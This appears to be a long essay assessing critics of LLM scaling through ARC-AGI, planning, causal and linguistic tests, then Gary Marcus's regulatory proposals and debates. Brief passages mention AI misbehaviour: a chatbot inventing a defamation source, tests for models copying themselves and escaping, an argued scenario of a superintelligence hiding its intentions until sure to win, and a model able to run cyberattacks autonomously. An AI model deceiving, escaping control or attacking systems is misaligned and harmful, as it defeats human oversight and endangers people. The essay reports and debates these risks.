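Chollet's best evidence comes from the period before o3, when four years of scaling raised the ARC score from 0% to 5%. Brute-force search through simple programs had reached as much as 50% years earlier. In 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubted LLMs and scale could solve ARC. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* examines that exchange. He also said that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field towards LLMs, a remark that Afifi-Sabet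 (2026) quoted again in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the reasoning model o3 a "genuine breakthrough". In his theory, an LLM is a store of small programs learned from text. A prompt retrieves one and runs it, which fails when a task needs a program that isn't in the store. He thought o3 could build a new program by searching through possible chains of reasoning, each a set of instructions in ordinary words. Chollet now accepted that such systems could adapt to novelty, but he still held that scaling alone, by training a bigger GPT-4, could not have produced these results.

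He was guessing about the search. Nat McAleese, then at OpenAI, described o3 as the product of further scaling up reinforcement learning, which would make it a success for a different kind of scaling. The model had trained on 75% of the public training puzzles. Even at the cheaper setting, it cost $26 a puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5.

ARC-AGI-2 restored the gap between people and models for a while. The released o3 scored 3%, against 60% for the average person, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. In late 2025, Chollet still wrote in the abstract of *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". By then ARC Prize had recorded a score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for a system that used Gemini 3 Pro to propose and refine its answers.

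ARC-AGI-3 gives the player a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. A system scores 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than the human baseline, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. When the best models were scoring under 10%, OpenAI said the test setup was partly to blame. Its remedy, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), was to let the model keep its reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

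The same two features account for Astra's two scores. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the other also keeps its hidden reasoning. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage under those conditions. But human players don't forget their reasoning after every move, so 99.9% is the fairer measure of whether Astra can do the task. Other harnesses have had effects just as large. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by putting it inside an agent system, and Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened and use it to plan.

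Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Astra did very well on Chollet's own definition, but the action count covers only experience gained within the game. His definition also covers what the learner brings to the game, and Astra had been trained on vastly more text than any person has read.

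ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" but not AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. Marcus likewise expects Astra to struggle with open-ended tasks. Chollet proposed a different criterion in 2024, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Such tasks are getting harder to make. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 at most 20 months, and ARC-AGI-3 a little over five months. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next version will test the invention of new ideas, which most people don't find easy either.

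ARC provides less clear evidence about symbols. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest program that explains the example grids. Alone it got 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC, the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it got 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, where NVARC had scored 27.64% the year before. The gain suggests that the two methods solve somewhat different puzzles, as Marcus would expect. But it is small compared with the later rise to 91.25%, and a network of only 76 million parameters, far smaller than GPT-2, has since reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, which also counts somewhat against the view that size is what matters.

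### Mitchell's altered problems

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether a correct answer shows that a model has grasped the rule. She and her colleagues gave five models ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, then asked them to use the same rule in other ways: writing it as a program, telling valid examples from invalid ones, making a new example, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from output to input. The three proprietary models solved 84% to 89% of the original puzzles, but the five models passed every further test on only 21% to 58% of puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed every further test on 1% to 8%.

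Some of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each of five independent tests 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time. But the scores on the new puzzles are low even allowing for this, since they imply a success rate of roughly 40% to 60% on each test. Models also broke rules they had stated correctly. However, most of them ran at low reasoning effort, and all are older than Astra. The human check on the new puzzles covered only the ordinary task, so nobody knows how far people's scores would drop.

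Mitchell had used altered problems before, with letter strings. If abcd becomes abce, then ijkl should become ijkm. If e and m swap places in the alphabet, the letter after l is e, so the answer becomes ijke. Lewis and Mitchell found in 2024 that people still did well with rearranged alphabets, while GPT models did much worse than with the normal one. Taylor Webb and colleagues, who had reported human-level analogies in GPT-3, replied that the models were failing to count positions in an unfamiliar list, and that GPT-4 did well once it could run code to do the counting. If they are right, the models did have a weakness, but it may have been in counting rather than analogy.

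### Kambhampati and planning

Kambhampati, an Arizona State University professor who has worked on automated planning for decades, argues that LLMs retrieve plans that resemble ones they have read and cannot reliably work out new ones. His main test is Blocksworld, one of the oldest problems in AI, in which a robot hand holds one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top. If C sits on A, B is on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, the hand must first put C on the table, then B on C, then A on B. Putting B on C first would leave A under both.

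The disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, is the same problem with different words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", stacking becomes "overcome", and one object "craves" another instead of sitting on it. An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the words. A system that relies on remembered text about blocks should do much worse on the disguised one.

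In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati reported that older LLMs did much worse on planning problems when the problems were disguised. GPT-4o solved 35.5% of 600 ordinary problems and the best LLM solved 62.6%, but no LLM reached 5% on the disguised ones. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of ordinary problems that needed at least 20 steps, and it often produced plans for problems that had no solution. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved every solvable problem in a fraction of a second.

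In Kambhampati's own design, LLM-Modulo, the LLM only proposes plans, and separate programs check whether each action is allowed and whether the last one reaches the goal. If a check fails, the LLM receives the error and tries again. Any plan that passes is correct if the checkers describe the problem correctly, but the system produces no plan if the LLM doesn't propose a correct one within the allotted tries. With up to 15 rounds, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary Blocksworld problems but only 10% of disguised ones.

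He reads the progress of reasoning models as support for this design, because developers train them on answers that a checker has approved. He also doubts that the steps these models write are reasoning. In a 2025 experiment, he and his colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes after writing out a search, and found that models trained on searches from unrelated mazes did about as well. This is good evidence against treating the written steps as a record of the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the resulting plans are wrong.

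A dispute over Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) showed that these tests can mislead. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models failed on puzzles above a certain size, including the Tower of Hanoi, and Marcus publicised the result widely. Critics pointed out that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that writing out every move for a tall tower can exceed a model's output limit. The shortest solution for ten discs takes 1,023 moves.

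Models have done better on later tests. In late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguising the names in the tasks still lowered the performance of every model they tried, but by less than it had for earlier models. ARC-AGI-3 gives models even less to go on, since its games come with no names or rules, and Astra planned its way through them. Kambhampati's claim that LLMs can't plan was right about the models he first tested, but it is out of date for the leading models of 2026. An external checker still offers a guarantee that a neural network can't.

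### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a UCLA computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, made a more theoretical objection. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he sorted causal questions into three levels. To illustrate the difference, suppose a storm comes on 10% of all days, but on 80% of days when the barometer reads low.

- **Seeing:** how likely is a storm, given a low reading? The answer is 80%, and records of past days are enough to find it.
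- **Doing:** how likely is a storm if someone pushes the needle down? It is still 10%, because the needle doesn't cause the weather. Pearl writes this as P(storm | do(low)), to distinguish it from P(storm | low).
- **Imagining:** yesterday the needle fell and a storm came. Would it have come if the needle had been stuck? Yes, almost certainly, since the storm itself is evidence that the air pressure had dropped.

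Pearl argued that deep learning was stuck on the first level, fitting curves to observations. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that answering questions on one level with data from the level below almost always requires further assumptions.

The theorem is sound, but LLMs are trained on physics textbooks and reports of experiments as well as barometer readings. Pearl accepted this in a 2023 interview with *Amstat News*, saying that the people who wrote the texts already had causal models, which a program could pick up without seeing the underlying data. Kıcıman and colleagues found that year that GPT-4 correctly picked the cause from a pair of named variables 97% of the time. When Jin and colleagues removed the familiar names and asked which causal claims followed from a set of correlations, models of the period did little better than chance, much as they had on Mystery Blocksworld.

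Agents can also get past the barrier by acting. A model that presses an unknown control in ARC-AGI-3 and watches what moves is running an experiment, which gives it evidence on Pearl's second level, intervention. Experiments are easy in this setting because the same action in the same state always has the same effect, which a doctor trying to learn whether a drug worked can't assume.

### Chomsky's impossible languages

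In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a March 2023 *New York Times* essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that programs like ChatGPT can't explain why human languages are as they are, because the programs learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well. Children, they argued, can acquire only certain kinds of grammar.

Kallini and colleagues tested the factual part in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text and trained small GPT-2 models on each version. In some versions they shuffled the words. In another they moved the verb's ending four words along, as in "She water the two old trees S". No known human language uses a rule based on counting words like this. The models learned ordinary English more easily than the impossible versions.

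That contradicts the "equally well" claim, at least for English. It doesn't show that the models share a child's preferences, because shuffling removes order that would help any predictor. In 2025, Yang and colleagues extended the test to 12 languages and found that GPT-2 mostly preferred each real language to its altered versions, but could not cleanly separate all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Ziv and colleagues, also in 2025, found no systematic preference. Chomsky still has a fair point about linguistics, but even if he is entirely right about it, scaling could still produce a machine that proves theorems.

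### Brooks's forecasts and driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, focuses mostly on how people misjudge progress. His 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* lists common mistakes. One is assuming that a machine that can perform a task has the wider competence of a person who can do the same. Another is assuming that exponential growth will continue indefinitely. The iPod's memory, for example, grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. If it had then doubled every year, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017.

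On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions with dates attached, which he has promised to score every year until 2050. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and when it did not, Brooks's caution about driverless cars looked wise. But Brooks also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024. Brooks objects that remote staff help the cars when they get stuck, but the staff advise the cars and don't steer them, so on an ordinary reading he was wrong by eight years.

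Marcus attributed the slow start to rare situations. In his *Nautilus* essay he described a Tesla that encountered a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road. It recognised neither the person, who was partly hidden by the sign, nor the sign, which was out of its usual place, and the driver had to take over. Each such event is unlikely, but there are endless kinds, so no amount of recorded driving will include them all.

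Robotaxi services have grown anyway. By February 2026 Waymo was giving about 400,000 paid rides a week in six US metropolitan areas. By its own analysis of 127 million miles, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 rides a week in late 2025. Waymo's cars rely on detailed maps and laser sensors as well as on learning from examples.

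Rare situations still cause trouble for robotaxis. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars were designed to treat each junction as a four-way stop, but many sent requests to remote staff to confirm it. The requests piled up, cars blocked the streets, and Waymo suspended the service. A robotaxi can handle most unexpected situations by stopping and requesting help, though this works less well when many cars need help at once. This fallback is why the problem Marcus raised delayed the industry without defeating it.

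## Marcus's case for regulation and his place among the camps

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Marcus testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. Marcus told the senators that companies had built machines like "bulls in a china shop", powerful but reckless and hard to control. One of his examples was a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. He was now using his long-standing complaint about unreliability to argue for new laws.

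### What he asked the Senate for

Senator John Kennedy told each witness to name two or three specific rules. The U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, records three requests from Marcus. The first was a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines. The second was a nimble agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. The third was public money for research into making models more trustworthy, not just bigger.

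A month later, he expanded on his proposals in written answers to the senators, *Replies to Senate Queries* (2023). A company planning a large release would have to submit a safety case, which outside experts would examine and could send back for more data. Small research releases would need little more than registration. He also wanted licences and watermarks so that victims could trace a harm to its source, and liability for companies whose tools help others cause harm, for example by mass-producing misinformation.

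| | Marcus | Altman | Montgomery |
|---|---|---|---|
| New US agency | Yes, probably at Cabinet level | Yes | No, build on existing regulators |
| Licences | Yes, after a safety case | Yes, above a threshold of capability | Possibly, for some tools |
| Checks | Outside scientists, before and after release | Set safety tests and independent audits | Impact assessments for high-risk uses |
| International body | Yes | Yes, or at least shared standards | Praised the EU's risk-based approach |

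Altman agreed with Marcus less than the headlines suggested. He wanted tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was not meant for the abilities models had at the time. Marcus wanted somebody to check any product about to reach 100 million people, however modest its abilities.

The day after the hearing, Marcus said he had seen "a lot of seriousness" from the senators, ITPro Today reported. The subcommittee held another hearing in July, but Congress has created neither the agency nor the review. Marcus wrote in 2026 that "nothing substantial has been put to a vote". That is a little harsh, since Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025 against non-consensual intimate images, including those made with AI. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 that year to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI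 laws from a budget bill. The states have done far more. By one count, they considered over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted just under 150. The nearest thing to Marcus's review is a federal centre that tests new models before release, but only if companies volunteer them.

### The international agency

A month before the hearing, Marcus and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel had proposed an International Agency for AI in an *Economist* article, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. They cited risks ranging from cybercrime and misinformation to the design of new toxins. The agency would be global, neutral and non-profit, and would look for technical and political ways to make AI safe. Governments, large companies, universities and non-profits would take part. The research side came from the "CERN for AI" that Marcus first suggested in 2017, named after the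 European physics laboratory that many countries fund together. He intended it for problems too big for one laboratory and not profitable enough for the large companies.

Marcus's practical argument was for international coordination. He told Fox News, in *Do we need a UN for AI?*, that 37 countries had passed AI laws in the previous year, "each of them doing their own thing". At the hearing he added that companies would not want to train a separate, expensive model for every jurisdiction. Altman had told him privately beforehand that he liked the idea. To Marcus's amazement, Altman repeated it to the senators and compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

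Senator Richard Durbin asked how the proposed international agency would get its authority, and Marcus replied that this was "probably over my pay grade". The question of authority is the weakest part of the proposal. Marcus and Reuel offered the International Civil Aviation Organization as one model, and The Decoder noted that it advises states. The Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warns that governments could use such an agency to police what people do with AI. An agency that only advises would do little to justify that fear, but it would also have no way to stop a country that ignored its advice.

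### The demands of *Taming Silicon Valley*

By 2024 Marcus was addressing citizens more than senators. In *Taming Silicon Valley*, he blames four things: a flawed technology, companies whose talk of responsibility doesn't match their conduct, hype, and the concentration of power in a few firms. He makes eleven demands: data rights, privacy, transparency, liability, AI literacy, independent oversight, several layers of oversight, incentives for good AI, a nimble agency, international governance, and research into trustworthy AI.

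Much of Marcus's case for regulation rests on the economic idea of an externality, a cost that a business imposes on others without paying for it. In *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, an interview with Hendrix (2024), he compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to clean up. Liability would make the companies pay. Tax incentives would reward them for building something better, and government research would support approaches that investors ignore.

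Marcus called an AI agency the best thing Congress could create, because legislators are too slow to write a new law for each model. He said senators shouldn't be expected to judge the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6, just as they aren't expected to review the trial data for a drug like Wegovy. He also thought existing law had gaps. For instance, defamation law often depends on the speaker's state of mind, and a chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense. He admitted that Congress was unlikely to act soon.

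### The image experiments

Copyright is the harm for which Marcus has gathered the most evidence himself. In late 2023 he began working with Reid Southen, an artist who had worked on films including *The Matrix Resurrections*. They tested an early version of Midjourney V6, a popular image generator, and published the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2024. Marcus and Southen, in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, made their prompts less specific at each step:

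1. Southen named a film, such as *Avengers: Infinity War*, and got images nearly identical to shots from it.
2. They described characters without naming them or their films. Midjourney still drew Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian.
3. They asked for film-like images in general. The single word "screencap" was enough to produce what looked like frames from real films.

In two weeks, Marcus and Southen found hundreds of recognisable characters in Midjourney's images. They then tried OpenAI's DALL-E 3, with similar results. The prompt "animated toys" produced a range of trademarked characters, and a request for an Italian plumber produced Nintendo's Mario. Midjourney banned Southen after he reported the first results, then banned three more accounts he opened to continue the work.

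The second and third steps matter most for the law, because they mean a user could infringe copyright without trying to, and perhaps without knowing. Most people would recognise Mario, but few would recognise the work of a little-known photographer. The study can't show how often this happens, because Marcus and Southen searched for prompts that worked, judged the likenesses by eye and did not report how many attempts failed. They called similar findings about text "existence proofs", and the term fits their own findings too. Other users quickly got similar results, as did a journalist at *Tom's Hardware*.

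People disagree about how hard the problem is to fix. Retraining without unlicensed images would work, but it would be expensive and might make the pictures worse. Filters on prompts miss indirect requests and block innocent ones, such as "a toilet in a desolate sun baked landscape", which Bing refused to draw. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are usually sceptical of AI companies, thought that developers could filter out close copies fairly easily and that the greater injustice was training on artists' work without their consent. In *No, multimodal ChatGPT is not going to “trivially” solve Generative AI's copyright problems*, Marcus disagreed about the filtering.

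His own remedy, which he set out in his answers to the Senate, also covers training. Companies would need permission and a licence for every copyrighted work they train on. After perhaps three years, they could no longer legally use copyrighted material in any system that could not identify its sources so that their creators could be paid. Current networks can't meet that condition because they keep no separate records. The rule would push companies towards a different kind of AI, which is partly what Marcus wants.

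Existing law may be able to solve part of the problem. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 and included similar images in their complaint. A studio can afford that lawsuit, but an illustrator who has no way to find out whether a company used her work probably can't.

### From a test for bills to a boycott

In May 2026 Marcus was more cautious about new laws. Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026) proposed a three-stage test for bills in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*. Legislators first replace "AI" with "software" in the bill and see whether existing law already covers the harm. If it does, regulatory guidance is enough. If it doesn't, they weigh the bill's effects on harm, national security, innovation and competition. In the third stage, a bill that survives must target whoever can prevent the harm, work even if people switch to unregulated substitutes, adapt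 over time, and suit an agency able to enforce it.

Sonnenfeld and colleagues argue that mandatory approval of the most advanced models fails this test because most harms arise from how people deploy a model, open-source models would escape the rule, no agency has the expertise, and the cost would protect the four or five largest firms from competitors. They think a narrower version, limited to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would pass. The article credits Marcus with proposing FDA-like vetting in 2023. Its rejection of broad mandatory approval is a real retreat from his Senate testimony, though he may have made some concessions to his two co-authors.

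Four months later he went much further in the other direction. On 9 September, *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) called for a public boycott and for a pause in building, "or at least deploying", incorrigible AI, his term for AI that people can't trust or align with human values. He wrote that companies should also stop giving such systems access to the internet until there are better technical and political answers. He had suggested a boycott in 2024, mainly over unpaid artists and discrimination. He made the new call in response to a public statement by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10% and said that nobody yet had a plan for aligning superintelligence.

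Marcus would lift the pause if the leading companies "get their house in order". On the technical side, he wants AI that follows instructions reliably and consistently. Developers could either make LLMs do this or start again with determinism as the central aim, so that the same input always gives the same output. He sets no error rate and names no judge, so a company would not know when it had done enough. Determinism is also a poor measure of safety. In 2012 Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes because its conventional trading software ran faulty code exactly as written. Engineers can at least reproduce and repair such a fault much more easily than one in an LLM.

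Marcus answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it is "time to make a deal with China". He also quotes the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that companies using China as the reason to build something dangerous should be very sure China would build it anyway. That is a good challenge to the companies, but a deal would still need some way to detect secret training. Without one, development could move abroad or to open-source models, and the pause would fail the test Marcus had helped to write in May. The boycott avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a regulator. However, it would require a great many people to give up products they find useful, and in 2024 Marcus doubted that enough would.

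### Dangerous without being intelligent

Marcus's critics sometimes find it odd that he calls LLMs both unimpressive and dangerous. His explanation is that danger depends on how much power people give a system and how often it fails, and neither requires high intelligence. Calcalist's *This is the teenage phase of AI* quotes his short version: "Tools with extraordinary power that are completely unreliable". Simple arithmetic shows why wide use matters. Expected harm is roughly

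$$H = N \times p \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of actions that systems take, $p$ is the chance that an action goes badly wrong and $D$ is the average damage when it does. If AI agents take a billion actions a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, there will be 1,000 bad failures a day. Making the systems ten times more reliable will not reduce the total if people then use them ten times as much, or trust them with decisions where mistakes do ten times the damage.

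Marcus's case for regulation connects to his technical work through his point that LLMs can't be relied on to obey rules. In *Not on the Best Path*, an interview with Hoffmann, he pointed out that telling a model not to lie or discriminate does not guarantee that it won't. If he is right, the weakness LLMs have with facts and arithmetic also affects how they follow safety instructions.

Some people accept that the systems are flawed but see little need for special regulation. Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, took this view in *AI in the Crosshairs*, his review of *Taming Silicon Valley* for the Washington Free Beacon. He argued that Marcus overstates the harms, that users have learned not to take chatbots at face value, and that companies correct their mistakes, as Google did after Gemini drew black founding fathers. Rosen would leave standards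 to industry associations.

The record on elections supports Rosen to some extent. In April 2023 Marcus feared that digital manipulation would make the 2024 US election a "train wreck", as Marketplace's *Without AI regulation, the “information apocalypse” looms, expert says* (2023) reported. Narayanan and Kapoor later examined 78 uses of AI in 2024 elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive. Much of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. But Rosen's argument works best for mistakes that users can see and companies can correct in time. It applies much less well to the professor whom a chatbot falsely accuses, or to anyone harmed by an agent that acts before a person has checked its work.

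The opposite objection is that Marcus's doubts about AI's abilities encourage people to underrate the risk. He told the Senate that AGI might be 50 years away, and in 2024 he said that executives used doomsday talk to distract from present harms. He never called the long-term risk imaginary, and in 2023 he wrote, "We need to consider both current AI risk and AGI risk." Even so, his low estimate of AI's abilities affected the rules he proposed. His 2023 scheme reserved serious scrutiny for large-scale releases and asked for little more than registration for small ones. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from the public because it could carry out cyberattacks autonomously. A review required only before a product reached millions of people would not have covered it.

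Mythos also counts against his statement in September that the problem is machines being too unreliable, not "too smart". A model that hacks reliably is more dangerous in the wrong hands than one that often fails. Unreliability can cause accidental harm, but regulators also have to consider deliberate harm, and Altman's capability threshold was the better trigger for that.

### Doomers, boosters and the AI-ethics camp

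People in the AI debate often sort one another into three loose camps. Doomers fear human extinction, boosters want faster development, and the AI-ethics camp stresses present harms and corporate power. Marcus agrees with each on something important.

Marcus has twice joined the doomers in calling for a pause, first by signing the open letter of March 2023 and then with his boycott. He and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also share some of the doomers' alarm. In *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus wrote that he and Hinton disagree about symbols, whether networks understand the world and how near AGI is, but that both are "really, deeply worried".

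He disagrees with the doomers about extinction. "My p(doom) is low; my p(dystopia) is high," he wrote in September, using the field's slang for the probability of disaster. By dystopia he means such things as AI-designed pathogens, wars started or worsened by disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks humans are too widely spread, genetically diverse and resilient for machines to kill everyone, and that people would fight back. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Marcus reviewed, that a superintelligent machine would hide its intentions until it was sure to win. Resilience is a good reason to expect survivors after a war or a pandemic, but a weaker one when an opponent plans to find those survivors. Marcus's low estimate therefore depends heavily on his belief that no such machine is near, and the results of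 2026 have made that belief harder to hold with confidence.

Marcus shares the boosters' hope that AI will transform science and medicine, and says in his book that he is "not anti-technology". Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and perhaps the best-known booster, argued in a 2023 essay that companies should build AI as fast and aggressively as they can. Marcus names him among those who deny that AI poses any risk, and points out how much money is at stake. Both men fear regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Andreessen concludes that governments should not give those companies a protected position, while Marcus concludes that independent scientists should help write and enforce the rules.

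His list of present harms, which includes biased hiring software, sexual deepfakes, unpaid artists and surveillance, could have come from the AI-ethics camp. Gry Hasselbalch, who works on data ethics, reviewed his book warmly in DataEthics.eu's *Gary Marcus’ New Book “Taming Silicon Valley”* (2024), and cited him as proof that "the most genuine tech optimist" can also be the sharpest critic. Others in the camp reject what he is optimistic about. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded an institute for AI ethics, was among the critics who said that the 2023 pause letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and neglected the people whom AI was already harming. In 2024 she and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that AGI is the wrong goal. They wrote that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas an engineer can test one built for a defined task.

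Marcus still wants AGI, if it is trustworthy. But Gebru and Torres's argument also raises a problem for his preferred model of regulation, the FDA. The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, at a particular dose, after trials on patients who have that condition. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed list of uses, so its examiners would have to guess which ones to test. His proposal to monitor products after release and recall the harmful ones would partly address this problem, because regulators could learn from uses that nobody had predicted.
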